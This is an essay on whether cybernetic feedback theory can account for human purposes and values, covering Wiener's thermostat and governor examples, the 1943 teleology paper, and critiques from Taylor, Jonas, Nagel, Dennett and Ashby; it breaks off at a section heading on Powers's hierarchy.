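# Can cybernetics account for human purposes and values? Feedback, selfhood, control and the limits of learned know-how

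## What did cybernetics say a human being is, and what is the objection?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named it in a 1948 book, after the Greek word for a steersman. The field grew out of his wartime work with the engineer Julian Bigelow on aiming anti-aircraft guns and a longer collaboration with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The three men came to think that a gun mounting, a ship's steering engine and a hand reaching for a pencil all work on the same principle, using information about their own results to correct what they do next. Wiener later applied this principle to learning, personal identity and society.

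The objection is that this picture describes how people pursue their goals but leaves out what those goals are and why they matter to them. Understanding the objection requires understanding the engineering first.

### Negative feedback

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) used a household thermostat as an example of feedback. Someone sets a dial to the temperature they want, say 20 degrees. This is the set point, the target state that a feedback system works to reach or keep. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the set point. Engineers call the difference the error. When the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the furnace damper or increases the flow of oil; when the room is too warm, it closes the damper or reduces the flow. Each correction changes the temperature, and the sensor's new reading determines the next correction.

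James Watt's governor does the same job for the speed of a steam engine, with no electrical parts. Two balls hang from rods on opposite sides of a shaft that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise, and as it slows, their weight pulls them down. Other rods link the balls to a collar on the shaft, which works the valves that admit steam. Rising balls close the valves and falling balls open them, so the engine gets less steam when it runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly. The governor has no dial, and its set point depends on the weights and lengths that the builder chose. Feedback of this kind is negative because, as Wiener noted, it opposes what the system is already doing.

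Machines that use feedback respond to what has actually happened, which clockwork cannot do. The figures on a music box dance their pattern whatever goes on around them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) gave the example of a lift. A door that opened whenever the lift was due would sooner or later open on an empty shaft. A safe door opens only when a signal confirms that the lift is there.

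Some algebra shows why engineers value feedback. Let X be the input that represents the set point, and let a motor multiply whatever signal it receives by A. Without feedback the output is AX, so a motor that loses half its strength, because the grease is cold or the load heavy, delivers half the result. Feedback subtracts λ times the measured output from X before the signal reaches the motor. The motor then receives Y = X − λAY, so Y = X/(1 + λA) and the output is AX/(1 + λA). With λ = 1 and A = 100, the output is about 0.990X. If the motor loses half its strength, so that A falls to 50, the output falls by only about one per cent, to 0.980X.

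But strong correction also risks instability. In real machines the correction takes time to arrive, and a strong correction that arrives late pushes the system past its target, which triggers a strong correction the other way. This is how a badly designed thermostat can cause violent temperature swings in a house. Wiener calculated that, for a mechanism that only delays its signal, λ must stay below 1 for the oscillation to die away.

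### Information, and the body

The signal from a thermostat to a furnace carries very little energy compared with the heat it releases. It matters because it guides the correction, and Wiener called what does the guiding "information". He described information broadly, as the content of what we exchange with the outer world as we adjust to it. He measured it in units of a single decision between two equally probable alternatives. A thermostat that can report only "too cold" or "warm enough" supplies at most one unit per report. The less probable a message is, the more information it carries, so clichés, as Wiener remarked, illuminate less than great poems. But a random string of letters is less probable than either, so by this measure it carries more information than the poem. The quantity tracks how far a message narrows the possibilities and doesn't measure whether the message was worth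 having.

Bodies hold many quantities steady by the same pattern of sensing and correction, which physiologists call homeostasis. People begin to notice when their temperature moves one degree from 98.6 Fahrenheit, and a ten-degree change will almost certainly kill them. Other mechanisms regulate the oxygen, carbon dioxide, salt and hormones in the blood. Wiener classed all of these as negative feedback of a kind also found in machines, though no one sets the body's targets the way a householder sets a thermostat.

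Wiener's bolder step was to treat voluntary movement as feedback too. When we decide to pick up a pencil, the nervous system reduces, moment by moment, how far we are from having done so, without our consciously ordering each muscle to contract. The evidence came from illness. In one form of syphilis, patients lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or something else makes up for the loss, as one would expect if information about the error never arrived. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that too much feedback should also do damage, so they asked Rosenblueth whether he knew of a disorder in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. He immediately identified purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

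Some years later Henry Singleton built a small three-wheeled cart for Wiener and his colleague J. B. Wiesner, with two photocells that steered it either towards a light or away from one. They called it the Moth when it sought light and the Bedbug when it fled. When its builders turned the steering feedback up too far, the cart swung more and more widely as it moved towards or away from the light. A second feedback loop, which controlled the position of the rudder, produced another tremor when overloaded, but in the dark, when the cart had nothing to steer by. Wiener compared this second tremor to Parkinson's disease, in which the hands may shake at rest and grow steadier when the patient reaches for something.

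The purpose tremor is good evidence, because the two men predicted what the fault would look like before they asked whether anyone suffered from it. The cart is weaker evidence, because its designers meant it to show both faults. Together they make a fair case that feedback regulates human movement, but neither helps explain why the patient wanted the glass of water.

### The person as a pattern

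From these pieces Wiener assembled a general account of what a human being is, starting from physics. In any isolated system, disorder, which physicists measure as entropy, tends to increase. Living things hold off this increase within their own borders for a time by taking in energy and information from outside. Some machines do too, and in this respect Wiener called the physical functioning of a living individual and the operation of the newer communication machines "precisely parallel". Both have sense organs that collect information, an inner apparatus that transforms it, and limbs or other parts that act on the world. In both, a report of the action actually performed then returns to the centre.

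The matter in a human body changes continually, so Wiener looked for personal identity in the pattern that homeostasis maintains. "We are not stuff that abides," he wrote, "but patterns that perpetuate themselves." He compared a person to a whirlpool in a river, and the individuality of a body to that of a flame. Because a pattern can be transmitted, he thought the idea of sending a human being by telegraph was not absurd, though it was far beyond existing technique. He placed the individuality of a mind in the memories it keeps and in its further development along lines already laid down.

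People also learn, and Wiener counted learning as feedback of a higher order. When someone picks up a pencil, feedback corrects a single movement. An animal learning a maze has to register whether its whole plan for running the maze has succeeded, and change the plan if it has not. Wiener called this a feedback of policies. Human beings are built for this kind of learning and may spend as much as forty per cent of a normal life as learners, whereas an ant goes through a metamorphosis that leaves little room for memory. Wiener concluded from this comparison that giving each person a fixed function for life, as an ant colony does, wastes human capacities and degrades human nature. His argument was partly practical, since a society organised this way would adapt badly to an uncertain future and might not last. But "degrades" is a judgement about what is worth protecting, which does not follow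 from the anatomy of ants and people.

He claimed that living things and machines that imitate life are both places where order increases for a while. But he denied that the specific physical, chemical and spiritual processes of life are the same as those in the machines, so it would be unfair to report him as saying that people are thermostats. He found words such as "life", "purpose" and "soul" "grossly inadequate" for precise scientific thinking, and held that we may call a machine alive or not as suits our convenience.

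### Why the model appealed

Cybernetics was attractive partly because it gave different fields a common language. When engineers, physiologists and mathematicians met at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44, each group found, by Wiener's account, that it could use ideas the others had developed further. A physiologist studying tremor and an engineer designing a steering gear could now recognise that they were working on the same problem. Cybernetics also had a philosophical appeal. Animals and people act as if guided by the outcome they are heading for, and one traditional explanation is a soul or a special vital force. Feedback offers a mechanism that anyone can take apart and inspect. The Moth finds the light using only wheels, motors, photocells and wiring.

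The first reviewers took this seriously but did not accept all of it. Von Neumann (1949), one of the founders of modern computing, reviewed the book in *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*. He found substance in Wiener's expectation that science would turn from problems of energy and substance to problems of organisation, information and control, and thought it very tempting to interpret many organs of the body as feedback mechanisms. But he also called the comparison of organisms with automata "dubious, difficult, and dangerously tempting". He expected several students of the subject to feel that Wiener had exaggerated the importance of feedback, though he was ready to excuse this in so fresh an approach. In *Cybernetics. Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* (1949), a reviewer for the Catholic journal *The Thomist* told philosophers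 that the book's facts and ideas deserved their study.

### Four charges

The complaint that cybernetics leaves out what is most human runs together four different charges.

One objection is that the cybernetic model of a human being lacks ends. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes negative feedback as reducing the distance between a result and a "pre-specified goal". On this view, how the goal gets specified is what most needs explaining. People pursue some things as final ends, for their own sake, and feedback toward a goal does not make that goal worth reaching.

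Another objection is that the cybernetic picture of a human being lacks a self. A thermostat responds to a cold room without the cold mattering to it, whereas a fever matters to the person who has it. According to this objection, a pattern could maintain itself without there being anyone for whom its survival is good or its breakdown bad.

The objection about control concerns the use of cybernetics on people. A theory of control can help a government or company change what people do and check that the change has happened. It does not explain why anyone should want to control them or who should benefit.

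A final objection is that the learning machines of cybernetics gain only know-how, the ability to do something well. A learning machine changes how it acts based on its past results, which it sorts into good and bad by a criterion such as winning a game. It may become superb at meeting that criterion and still have no knowledge of which goals are worth having.

Wiener is a source of this objection as well as its target. The last charge uses his own contrast, in which "know-what" is the knowledge by which we determine what our purposes are to be. He also raised the question about control. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a machine for governing whole populations. Wiener wrote in his reply that scientists must know "why we wish to control him", meaning man. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he tied the evaluation of human purposes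 to ethics and to the normative side of religion, as he tied power to control. He also acted on the distinction. After the war he refused to supply a missile project with a copy of his own earlier paper, and the journalist Doug Hill's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), in Technology and Society, recounts how such refusals hurt his career, finances and reputation. Wiener therefore did not overlook the question of what control is for, though whether his science has the means to answer it is a separate matter. He did not press the charges about ends and about the self in the same way. He preferred to put the troublesome words aside, which does not explain what people mean by them.

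Each of the four charges can also be true or false independently of the others. Showing that a feedback system can have ends would not show that it has a self. A company pursues profit, but few people believe that there is anyone besides its owners and staff to whom the profit matters. If the self could be explained too, the charge about control would be just as strong and might become stronger, because one can wrong a being to whom things matter. A defender of cybernetics might fully accept that charge and reply that no science gives reasons for its own use, just as ballistics gives no reason to fire. If the reply is sound, the charge is a warning to the people who apply the theory rather than a defect in the theory, and the questions about ends and selves are unaffected. As for know-how, many human beings have ends, a self and great skill, and still choose badly, so a lack of know-what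 would not by itself distinguish a machine from every person.

The charge about ends is a natural place to start, because the cyberneticists had an answer to it before their field had a name. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose in terms of observable behaviour.

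## Does correcting errors by feedback amount to having a purpose?

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 (*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, 1990), though the idea is as old as Aristotle. By the 1940s many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect, as if taking a drink caused the earlier movement of the arm towards the glass. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that scientists who rejected backward causes had also discarded the useful concept of purpose. They set aside the question of causes and defined purpose in terms of what an observer can record from outside.

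### The classification of 1943

The paper deliberately leaves what an object is made of, and how its parts fit together, to a different kind of study. An observer records the object's output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings, and relates this to its input, which is any outside event that modifies the object. The paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and sorts it by a series of two-way divisions.

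Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it only controls energy that stays outside it, in the moving air.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and purposeless, or random, otherwise. It defines a goal as "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation", in time or space, with some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the common view that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to produce random results. A clock is useful and runs in an orderly way, but they saw no particular final condition towards which it moves. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun can also be fired at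 random, so hitting a target is not part of the gun's own performance. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, steers itself towards the ship, and they called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divided purposeful behaviour according to whether signals from the goal correct it while it is under way. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for anything it sees after the start to alter the stroke, whereas a homing torpedo keeps correcting its course until it hits. They called only behaviour like the torpedo's "teleological", using the word to mean "controlled by negative feedback". Teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism, because the error that steers the torpedo at any moment is a fact about its present state.

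Purpose tremor supplied the medical evidence, as it later did in *Cybernetics*. In the 1943 paper, a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, and his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The paper also uses the glass to argue that someone who decides to drink selects a purpose rather than a particular movement. The paper suggests this is why physiologists had failed to reproduce voluntary movement by stimulating the motor cortex, since the electrode triggers the output without triggering a purpose.

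The last division separates behaviour that predicts from behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba follows a source without predicting where it will go. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either, because scent gives it information about place but not about time. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, so it has to predict one path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, and shooting with a bow takes prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in how high an order of prediction their nervous systems can manage.

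"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claimed that one scheme for classifying behaviour covers both machines and living things, and that no difference in kind between the two had so far appeared. It admitted that its definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague". To support the definition, it appealed to our awareness of our own voluntary acts, which it called the basis of the concept of purpose, rather than to outward observation. But we know awareness from the inside, and nothing in the torpedo's course gives a reason to suppose that the torpedo has any.

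### The exchange of 1950

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Richard Taylor (1950), a philosopher at Brown University, criticized the 1943 paper's definitions one by one. He remarked that a perfectly still object "behaves" under its definition if other things move around it, since the object changes in relation to its surroundings. He also found that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", so he read the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

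This second point is more serious than it first seems. A clockwork toy might wander over the floor and run down beside a chair leg. Its behaviour was active, because its spring supplied the energy, and it ended in a definite spatial relation to another object. The wording therefore allows an observer to interpret the chair leg as its goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly relying on a human purpose. A torpedo ends up against a hull, but it also ends up in fragments and a certain distance from port, and we pick the hull as its goal because we know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships.

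Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, without Bigelow. They defended their terms against Taylor's objections, but mainly argued that if purpose is to mean anything in science, we must be able to recognise it from the act, without speculating about what the actor is made of. They imagined a car following a man down a road, clearly in order to run him over. They thought it made no important difference to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver was a human being or a system of metal sense organs and controls. They had chosen their vocabulary to stress that people, as objects of scientific inquiry, do not differ from machines.

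The reply is right that we usually judge other people's purposes by what they do, but it doesn't follow that a purpose consists in behaviour. Similarly, a doctor recognises measles by the rash even though the disease itself is an infection.

Taylor used this gap in his rejoinder. He granted that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and accepted the rebuke that he had offered no account of purpose himself, so he gave one. On his account, behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires some future state, believes that the behaviour will help bring it about, and behaves accordingly. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. When a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor added that a person can know his own purpose without watching his behaviour, so observing the act can't be the only way to know a purpose.

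He also denied that the 1943 thesis was new. R. B. Perry had defended virtually the same view in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In 1914 Stevenson Smith had described many cases of this kind of self-adjustment without connecting them with purpose. Smith's precedent is awkward for the cyberneticists because, if self-adjustment can be fully described without the word "purpose", they need to explain what the word adds.

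Taylor's own account also has a gap. Because he allows unconscious desires and beliefs, he needs a reason for denying them to the torpedo, which steers left when its sensors register a ship on the left. It may well be absurd to say that the torpedo tacitly believes the ship is there, but his definition doesn't explain why. The definition also depends entirely on belief and desire, which it leaves unexplained.

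### Missing goals and too many goals

The Harvard philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959). One concerns goals that do not exist. On the 1943 definition, a goal is a relation to another object, and feedback works by signals from that object. But explorers who searched for the fountain of youth had a purpose, even though there was no fountain to reach or to send them signals. The same is true of a cat that crouches for an hour at a hole with no mouse in it.

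A natural repair is to locate the goal inside the seeker. When we look for misplaced car keys, we have a clear goal, but according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, we are guided by past experience rather than a future event. In the simpler case of a thermostat, the goal is the current dial setting, which stays at 20 degrees even if the furnace has broken down and the room will never be warm again. This repair handles missing goals well enough, but it abandons the 1943 method, because a memory or a dial setting is part of the inner organisation that the observer had agreed to ignore.

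Scheffler's other difficulty was that the same behaviour may fit several goals equally well. For example, the course of a torpedo that homes on the noise of a ship's propellers fits both the goal of reaching the ship and the goal of reaching the loudest noise in the water. A ship's crew can separate these two targets by towing a noisemaker on a long cable. If the torpedo turns and blows up the noisemaker, its builders will call this a miss, yet the error that its steering worked to reduce has fallen to zero, and nothing in its feedback registers a mistake. The torpedo made a mistake only if its goal was the ship, and in that case something outside the feedback loop makes that its goal. More experiments would rule out more candidate goals, but each would leave others that still fit the behaviour. This problem has a formal counterpart in attempts to infer what people value from what they do.

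Scheffler thought that learning could explain some of these cases. At first, a baby cries without any purpose. Its mother repeatedly comes when it cries, and eventually the baby cries because crying has brought her in the past. We can then say that it cries in order to bring her, even when she is out. This explanation refers only to past events, and it distinguishes the mother's arrival from the many other effects of crying, such as waking the neighbours. Later philosophers built theories of purpose on this pattern.

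### Jonas and the torpedo

The philosopher Hans Jonas published the best-known attack on the 1943 paper in 1953, in an essay on cybernetics and purpose. Taken apart into premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. If a goal is a final condition that behaviour reaches, everything has one. A clock's goal is to run down, a living thing's goal is death, and the goal of physical systems in general is maximum entropy.
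2. Limiting goals to systems with feedback does not help, since no part of the torpedo has the goal. The sensor responds to the ship, the steering gear turns the rudder, and a circuit joins the one to the other.
3. Put a human pilot in charge of the vessel and there is a goal, but it is his. He can walk away and take the purpose with him.
4. The torpedo therefore serves a purpose, because it is useful for someone's end, without having a purpose, which would be an end of its own. The theory confuses the two.

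The first premise is a fair criticism of the wording. Rosenblueth and colleagues had said that a clock has no particular final condition, but it does have one, which it reaches when nobody winds it. However, they also required behaviour to be *directed* to the condition, and their stricter, teleological class required correction of error. Death does not meet that requirement, because an animal does not look for another route to death when one is closed off. Entropy is harder to dismiss, since a gas stirred by a draught does settle back towards uniformity, rather as if it were correcting a disturbance. Jonas had found a flaw in the definition that needed further conditions to repair.

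The second premise proves little on its own. A thirsty person wants water, although no single nerve cell in that person does. If a whole can have a purpose that all its parts lack, finding no purpose in the torpedo's parts does not show that the torpedo has none. The premise depends on Jonas's further theory that organisms are wholes of the right kind, because they metabolize and so have needs, while torpedoes are mere assemblies.

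Jonas's argument relies mostly on the example of the pilot, and a cyberneticist can object that this example begs the question. An engineer can move the guidance unit from one torpedo to another. The first torpedo now runs straight and the second homes in on its target, so the ability to home moved with the unit, just as the purpose left with the pilot. If removing the pilot shows that the purpose was in him, then removing the guidance unit should show that a purpose was in it. Jonas can reply that the unit never had a purpose, but that is the point in dispute.

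A vessel with a pilot and a vessel with a guidance unit can follow exactly the same course. An observer who has agreed to ignore the inside therefore can't tell which component has the goal, or whether the whole vessel has it. Rosenblueth and Wiener's car example also replaces a human being with a mechanism and keeps the behaviour the same. They concluded that the difference did not matter to science, while Jonas concluded that behaviour was the wrong place to look for purpose. The swap itself supports neither conclusion, and each side drew the one that fitted what it already believed about the relation between behaviour and purpose.

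The pilot also differs from the guidance unit in having other ends, and we can say this without assuming the answer. He may want to get home alive, or doubt the orders, and he attacks the ship for the sake of something else he cares about. He might therefore quit, whereas a guidance unit stays in place until someone removes it. A cyberneticist could try to describe the pilot as a system with many goals, some of which govern others. That would be a more ambitious theory than the one in the 1943 paper, which counts a machine as intrinsically purposeful because it homes on one target.

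Some of the dispute comes from the word "intrinsic". Rosenblueth and colleagues meant that reaching a goal is part of how the torpedo works, which is not true of a gun. An older tradition, which *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces to Aristotle and Kant, calls a purpose extrinsic when a maker or user gives it to a thing, as with a knife, and intrinsic when it comes from the thing's own activity, as when an organism grows and repairs itself. The torpedo's purpose is therefore intrinsic in the cyberneticists' sense but extrinsic in Kant's. Only Kant's sense bears on whether the torpedo has a purpose of its own, and Nahas argues that cybernetics inherited its unclarity on this point from purposive behaviourism, an earlier school of psychology.

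### Nagel's conditions

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, offered a more exact account of goal-directed behaviour in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures published in 1977. In *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Simon (1976) placed him among the many writers, including R. B. Braithwaite and Gerd Sommerhoff, who tried to replace talk of goals with terms that do not mention goals.

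Nagel's mature account has three conditions. The first is plasticity, which means the system can reach the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. The second is persistence, which means it holds to the outcome when disturbed because a change in one of its variables compensates for a change in another. The third is the independence of these variables, which means the laws of nature allow any combination of their values at a given moment, within certain limits.

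A marble in a bowl shows why the condition on variables is needed. The marble rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back when someone pushes it, so it has both plasticity and persistence. But the force that returns it is mg sin θ, where m is the marble's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the slope of the bowl at that point. The marble's position therefore determines the force, and the marble can't be halfway up the side with no force drawing it down. In a thermostat, the corresponding variables are the room's temperature and the furnace's output. A cold room with the furnace off is physically possible, and cutting the wire would produce one. The thermostat therefore meets the condition, while the marble does not. The gas doesn't meet it either, because differences within it produce the flows that even them out. This answers the entropy part of Jonas's first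 premise.

The result of Nagel's test of independence depends on which physical arrangements we hold fixed. The force on the marble depends on its position only while the bowl keeps its shape, just as the furnace's output depends on the temperature only while the wiring is intact. In both cases, the link comes from a law and a physical arrangement together. A defender of Nagel can say that the thermostat has a separate part that serves only to link the furnace's output to the temperature, and that this part can fail without any change to the room or the furnace. That is a real difference from the marble and bowl, but probably one of degree.

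The conditions for goal-directedness must also allow for failure. A torpedo that runs out of fuel before reaching a ship was still directed at the ship until it stopped. The conditions therefore have to concern what the system would do across some range of disturbances, but they don't specify how wide that range must be.

Even with these matters settled, Nagel's account does not undermine Jonas's conclusion, because a thermostat satisfies all three conditions and hardly anyone thinks it has an end of its own. The account is best read as a theory of goal-directed behaviour. Adopting it would have helped Rosenblueth and colleagues explain how a torpedo differs from a marble, though not how it differs from a pilot, and would have required them to look inside the system for the variables.

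### Purposes from a history

In the 1970s, Larry Wright took up the idea that Scheffler had applied to learning. He proposed that a creature does something for the sake of a goal when the action tends to bring the goal about and the creature does it *because* of that tendency. He meant "because" in the ordinary causal sense. A cat stalks because stalking has tended to produce food, either for this cat or for its ancestors. No mouse has to be present, so the empty hole is no longer a puzzle. The account also limits which effects count as goals. Stalking also flattens the grass, but flattening grass is not a goal because it doesn't explain why the cat stalks.

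Ruth Millikan worked out a biological version in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart pumps and also makes a thumping sound, but pumping is its function because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts' pumping. Something can have a function it never performs. Nearly every sperm cell fails to reach an egg, but reaching one is still its function. This account handles failure better than Nagel's conditions do, since a thing's function depends on what its predecessors did and not on its own success rate.

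By this standard, a torpedo that follows a noisemaker has missed, because engineers kept the design for hitting ships. But that history depends on what the engineers wanted, which sounds much like Jonas's claim that the torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one.

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), used this difference to separate machines from animals. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. An installer connected the strip to the furnace because it bends in this way, so the reason for the connection is the installer's. In an animal that learns, an inner state that regularly accompanies food comes to control the animal's movements because it accompanies food and because those movements were rewarded. What the state indicates then explains the animal's own behaviour, with no installer involved. Dretske thought that inborn reflexes fall short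 of this. Natural selection explains why there are moths that dodge bats, but what a particular moth's own inner states indicate does not explain how that moth is wired.

Dretske keeps the distinction between serving a purpose and having one, and he draws it without anything that Jonas would count as an inner life. It is doubtful whether this should satisfy Jonas. A machine that changed its own connections in response to its results might qualify as having a purpose, provided that the standard for a good result was in some sense its own.

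A well-known objection to all such theories uses a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy walks to the man's house and opens his refrigerator. It has no history of selection or learning, so on these accounts it is not looking for food or pursuing any other goal. Millikan accepted this consequence. Others take the case as evidence that such a history is a sign of purpose but does not constitute it.

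The historical theory of function also has less fanciful problems. Capraru, who mostly supports the theory, finds that it has trouble with ascribing too many or too few functions, and with functions that a lineage loses as it evolves. He proposes adding a clause about contribution to a goal. If functions do need such a clause, a history of selection can't fully explain purposes, because the revised theory uses goals to define functions.

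### Dennett and the success of prediction

Daniel Dennett thought there was no further fact for Jonas to be right about. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett claimed in "True Believers" (1981) and elsewhere that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity has beliefs and goals in the full sense.

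The claim does not give everything a purpose. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is in the best possible spot, but this wouldn't help anyone predict anything they couldn't already predict. A thermostat is a marginal case because there is very little it can be right or wrong about. The torpedo is a clearer case. An officer who orders a noisemaker dropped overboard to decoy it can work out how it will turn from what it pursues, without a wiring diagram.

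Dennett also attacked the distinction between serving a purpose and having one. On his view, natural selection built human beings as machines for preserving genes, so if a purpose that comes from outside is not one's own, we have no purposes of our own either. The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a purpose from outside cannot be one's own. Children take many of their ends from their parents, and those ends are still theirs. But the argument leaves open whether everything given a purpose from outside has made it its own, as a child does. Jonas can give up the appeal to origins and hold that a purpose belongs to a being when achieving it makes a difference *to* that being. The dispute is then about what sort of being this can be true of.

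The two positions differ most sharply over Scheffler's problem of too many goals. When two descriptions of a system's goals predict its behaviour equally well, including everything it would do in other circumstances, Dennett says that no fact makes one of them correct. This is harder to accept about a woman who visits a rich uncle every Sunday and wonders whether she does it for love or for the inheritance than it is about a torpedo. She may deceive herself, and what she would do if he lost his money is excellent evidence, but she seems to be asking about something other than the most economical way to predict her visits. Taylor made a similar point in 1950, when he said that people can know their own goals without observing themselves. Dennett can answer that such self-knowledge is less secure than it feels, and a good deal of psychology supports him. Jonas's supporters will add that a prediction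 is itself something somebody wants, so the theory seems to make an exception for the theorist's own purposes.

### What Sachs accepts from Jonas

The philosopher Carl Sachs returned to the dispute in a 2023 article on naturalised teleology. He agrees with Jonas that cybernetics failed to give a scientific account of purpose. But Jonas held that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology, the study of lived experience, and not on scientific explanation, while Sachs thinks that more recent work on biological organisation succeeds where cybernetics did not. Broadly, that work points to how an organism's parts produce and maintain one another, so that the organism's activity helps keep it in existence. By contrast, a thermostat that warms a room does nothing to keep itself in existence.

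On this view, Jonas was right to separate serving a purpose from having one, but wrong to put the difference beyond the reach of science. Sachs therefore advises enactivists, who explain minds by the activity of living bodies, to do without Jonas's phenomenology in their scientific work, though he leaves open whether a wider philosophy of nature might need it. Nahas agrees with critics of Jonas's generation that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. He is more reserved than Sachs about the organisational theories. He thinks their focus on how purpose is physically realised leaves them with too narrow an account of what purposes explain. He proposes that agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life, and that the functions of artefacts such as torpedoes have to be understood through the goals of such agents.

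## Where do a feedback system's goals come from?

Even if feedback systems do have goals, something must determine what those goals are. A householder sets her thermostat to 20 degrees, and nothing in the circuit explains why she chose 20 rather than 16. She could leave the choice to a second device, which turns the dial down when the monthly fuel bill rises above £100 and up when it falls below. This second feedback loop now sets the target temperature, but it has its own set point, £100, which also has to come from somewhere. A third loop might adjust the fuel budget to keep her savings at a certain level, but something would then have to determine that level.

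An endless chain of loops would not fit inside a brain or a machine. The chain may end at a goal that no other loop sets, or it may form a circle in which each goal depends on others and none comes first. In most cybernetic theories, the chain ends in the body, at targets set by evolution. Theories of specifically human values tend to describe a circle.

Gary Cziko (2000), in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, pointed out that Wiener's diagrams obscure where goals come from. The set point enters from outside, as in a car's cruise control, where the driver presses a button to fix the speed. But nobody can set the driver's own goals that way. If a passenger asks him to slow down, he may speed up to annoy her. Cziko concluded that people's set points come from inside the nervous system, so theorists have to look for them there.

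### Ashby's essential variables

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stopped the regress at survival. One of his examples in *Design for a Brain* (1952) was a kitten beside a fire. At first it may sniff at a glowing coal or dab at it with a paw. Later it sits where the warmth is moderate and moves back if the fire flares up. The kitten has acquired the goal of keeping a certain distance from the fire without anyone teaching it.

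Ashby's explanation begins with what he called essential variables, quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar that must stay within limits for an animal to live. He made the connection with survival exact in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Let C be an operation that changes a mouse's state, such as an encounter with a cat, and list all the states in which the mouse is alive. The mouse always survives C if C turns every state on the list into a state on the list. This is also what it means for a set of states to be stable under C, so any theorem about stability applies to survival.

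An ordinary thermostat connected the wrong way round cannot learn to correct itself, so it will go on heating a room that is already too hot. Ashby's "ultrastable" system has a second feedback loop, which changes the connections of the first when an essential variable, one that must stay within limits for the system to survive, goes outside them. He built the homeostat to show how this works. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet and sent out a current in proportion to how far the magnet had swung from the centre. The currents moved the other magnets, so all four units continually disturbed and corrected one another. A stepping switch with 25 positions in each unit controlled the strength and direction of the incoming currents, which allowed 390,625 (25⁴) combinations.

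Many combinations were unstable and sent the magnets swinging to the ends of their range. When a magnet passed its limit, the switch in its unit moved to another position, whose settings Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until the magnet settled. If Ashby reversed a connection between two units, the homeostat would search for a new stable arrangement. He thought the kitten learns in broadly this way. Its nervous system changes until its behaviour no longer leads to burns, and that behaviour then persists. The goal of sitting a certain distance from the fire emerges by trial and error, without a higher loop to specify it.

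Random search can be very slow. If twenty switches each have an even chance of being right, and all must be right at once, success takes about a million trials on average. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated the machine inside a robot and found that adding units lengthened the search. But if the switches can settle one at a time, about forty trials are enough. Ashby therefore proposed that a brain consists of many partly independent ultrastable parts. Di Paolo (2006) thought ultrastability explained adaptation well if organisms face both frequent small disturbances and occasional lasting changes, but he noted that the mechanisms in organisms remain to be specified.

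The limits have to come from elsewhere. An animal inherits them, and Ashby chose them for the homeostat. Battle quotes Ashby's idea for a moving homeostat with its "critical states set so that it seeks situations of high illumination". The builder would decide that this machine should seek light, and the machine would find out how to reach it.

Survival also explains too few human goals. A hunger striker deliberately lets her blood sugar fall below a safe level for a cause. A defender of Ashby's theory could call this a breakdown of regulation, but that seems wrong about someone who acts calmly and on principle. The defender could instead add the cause to the striker's essential variables. But then "essential" would no longer mean necessary for life, and the theory would no longer explain why these variables have the limits they do.

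### Powers's hierarchy

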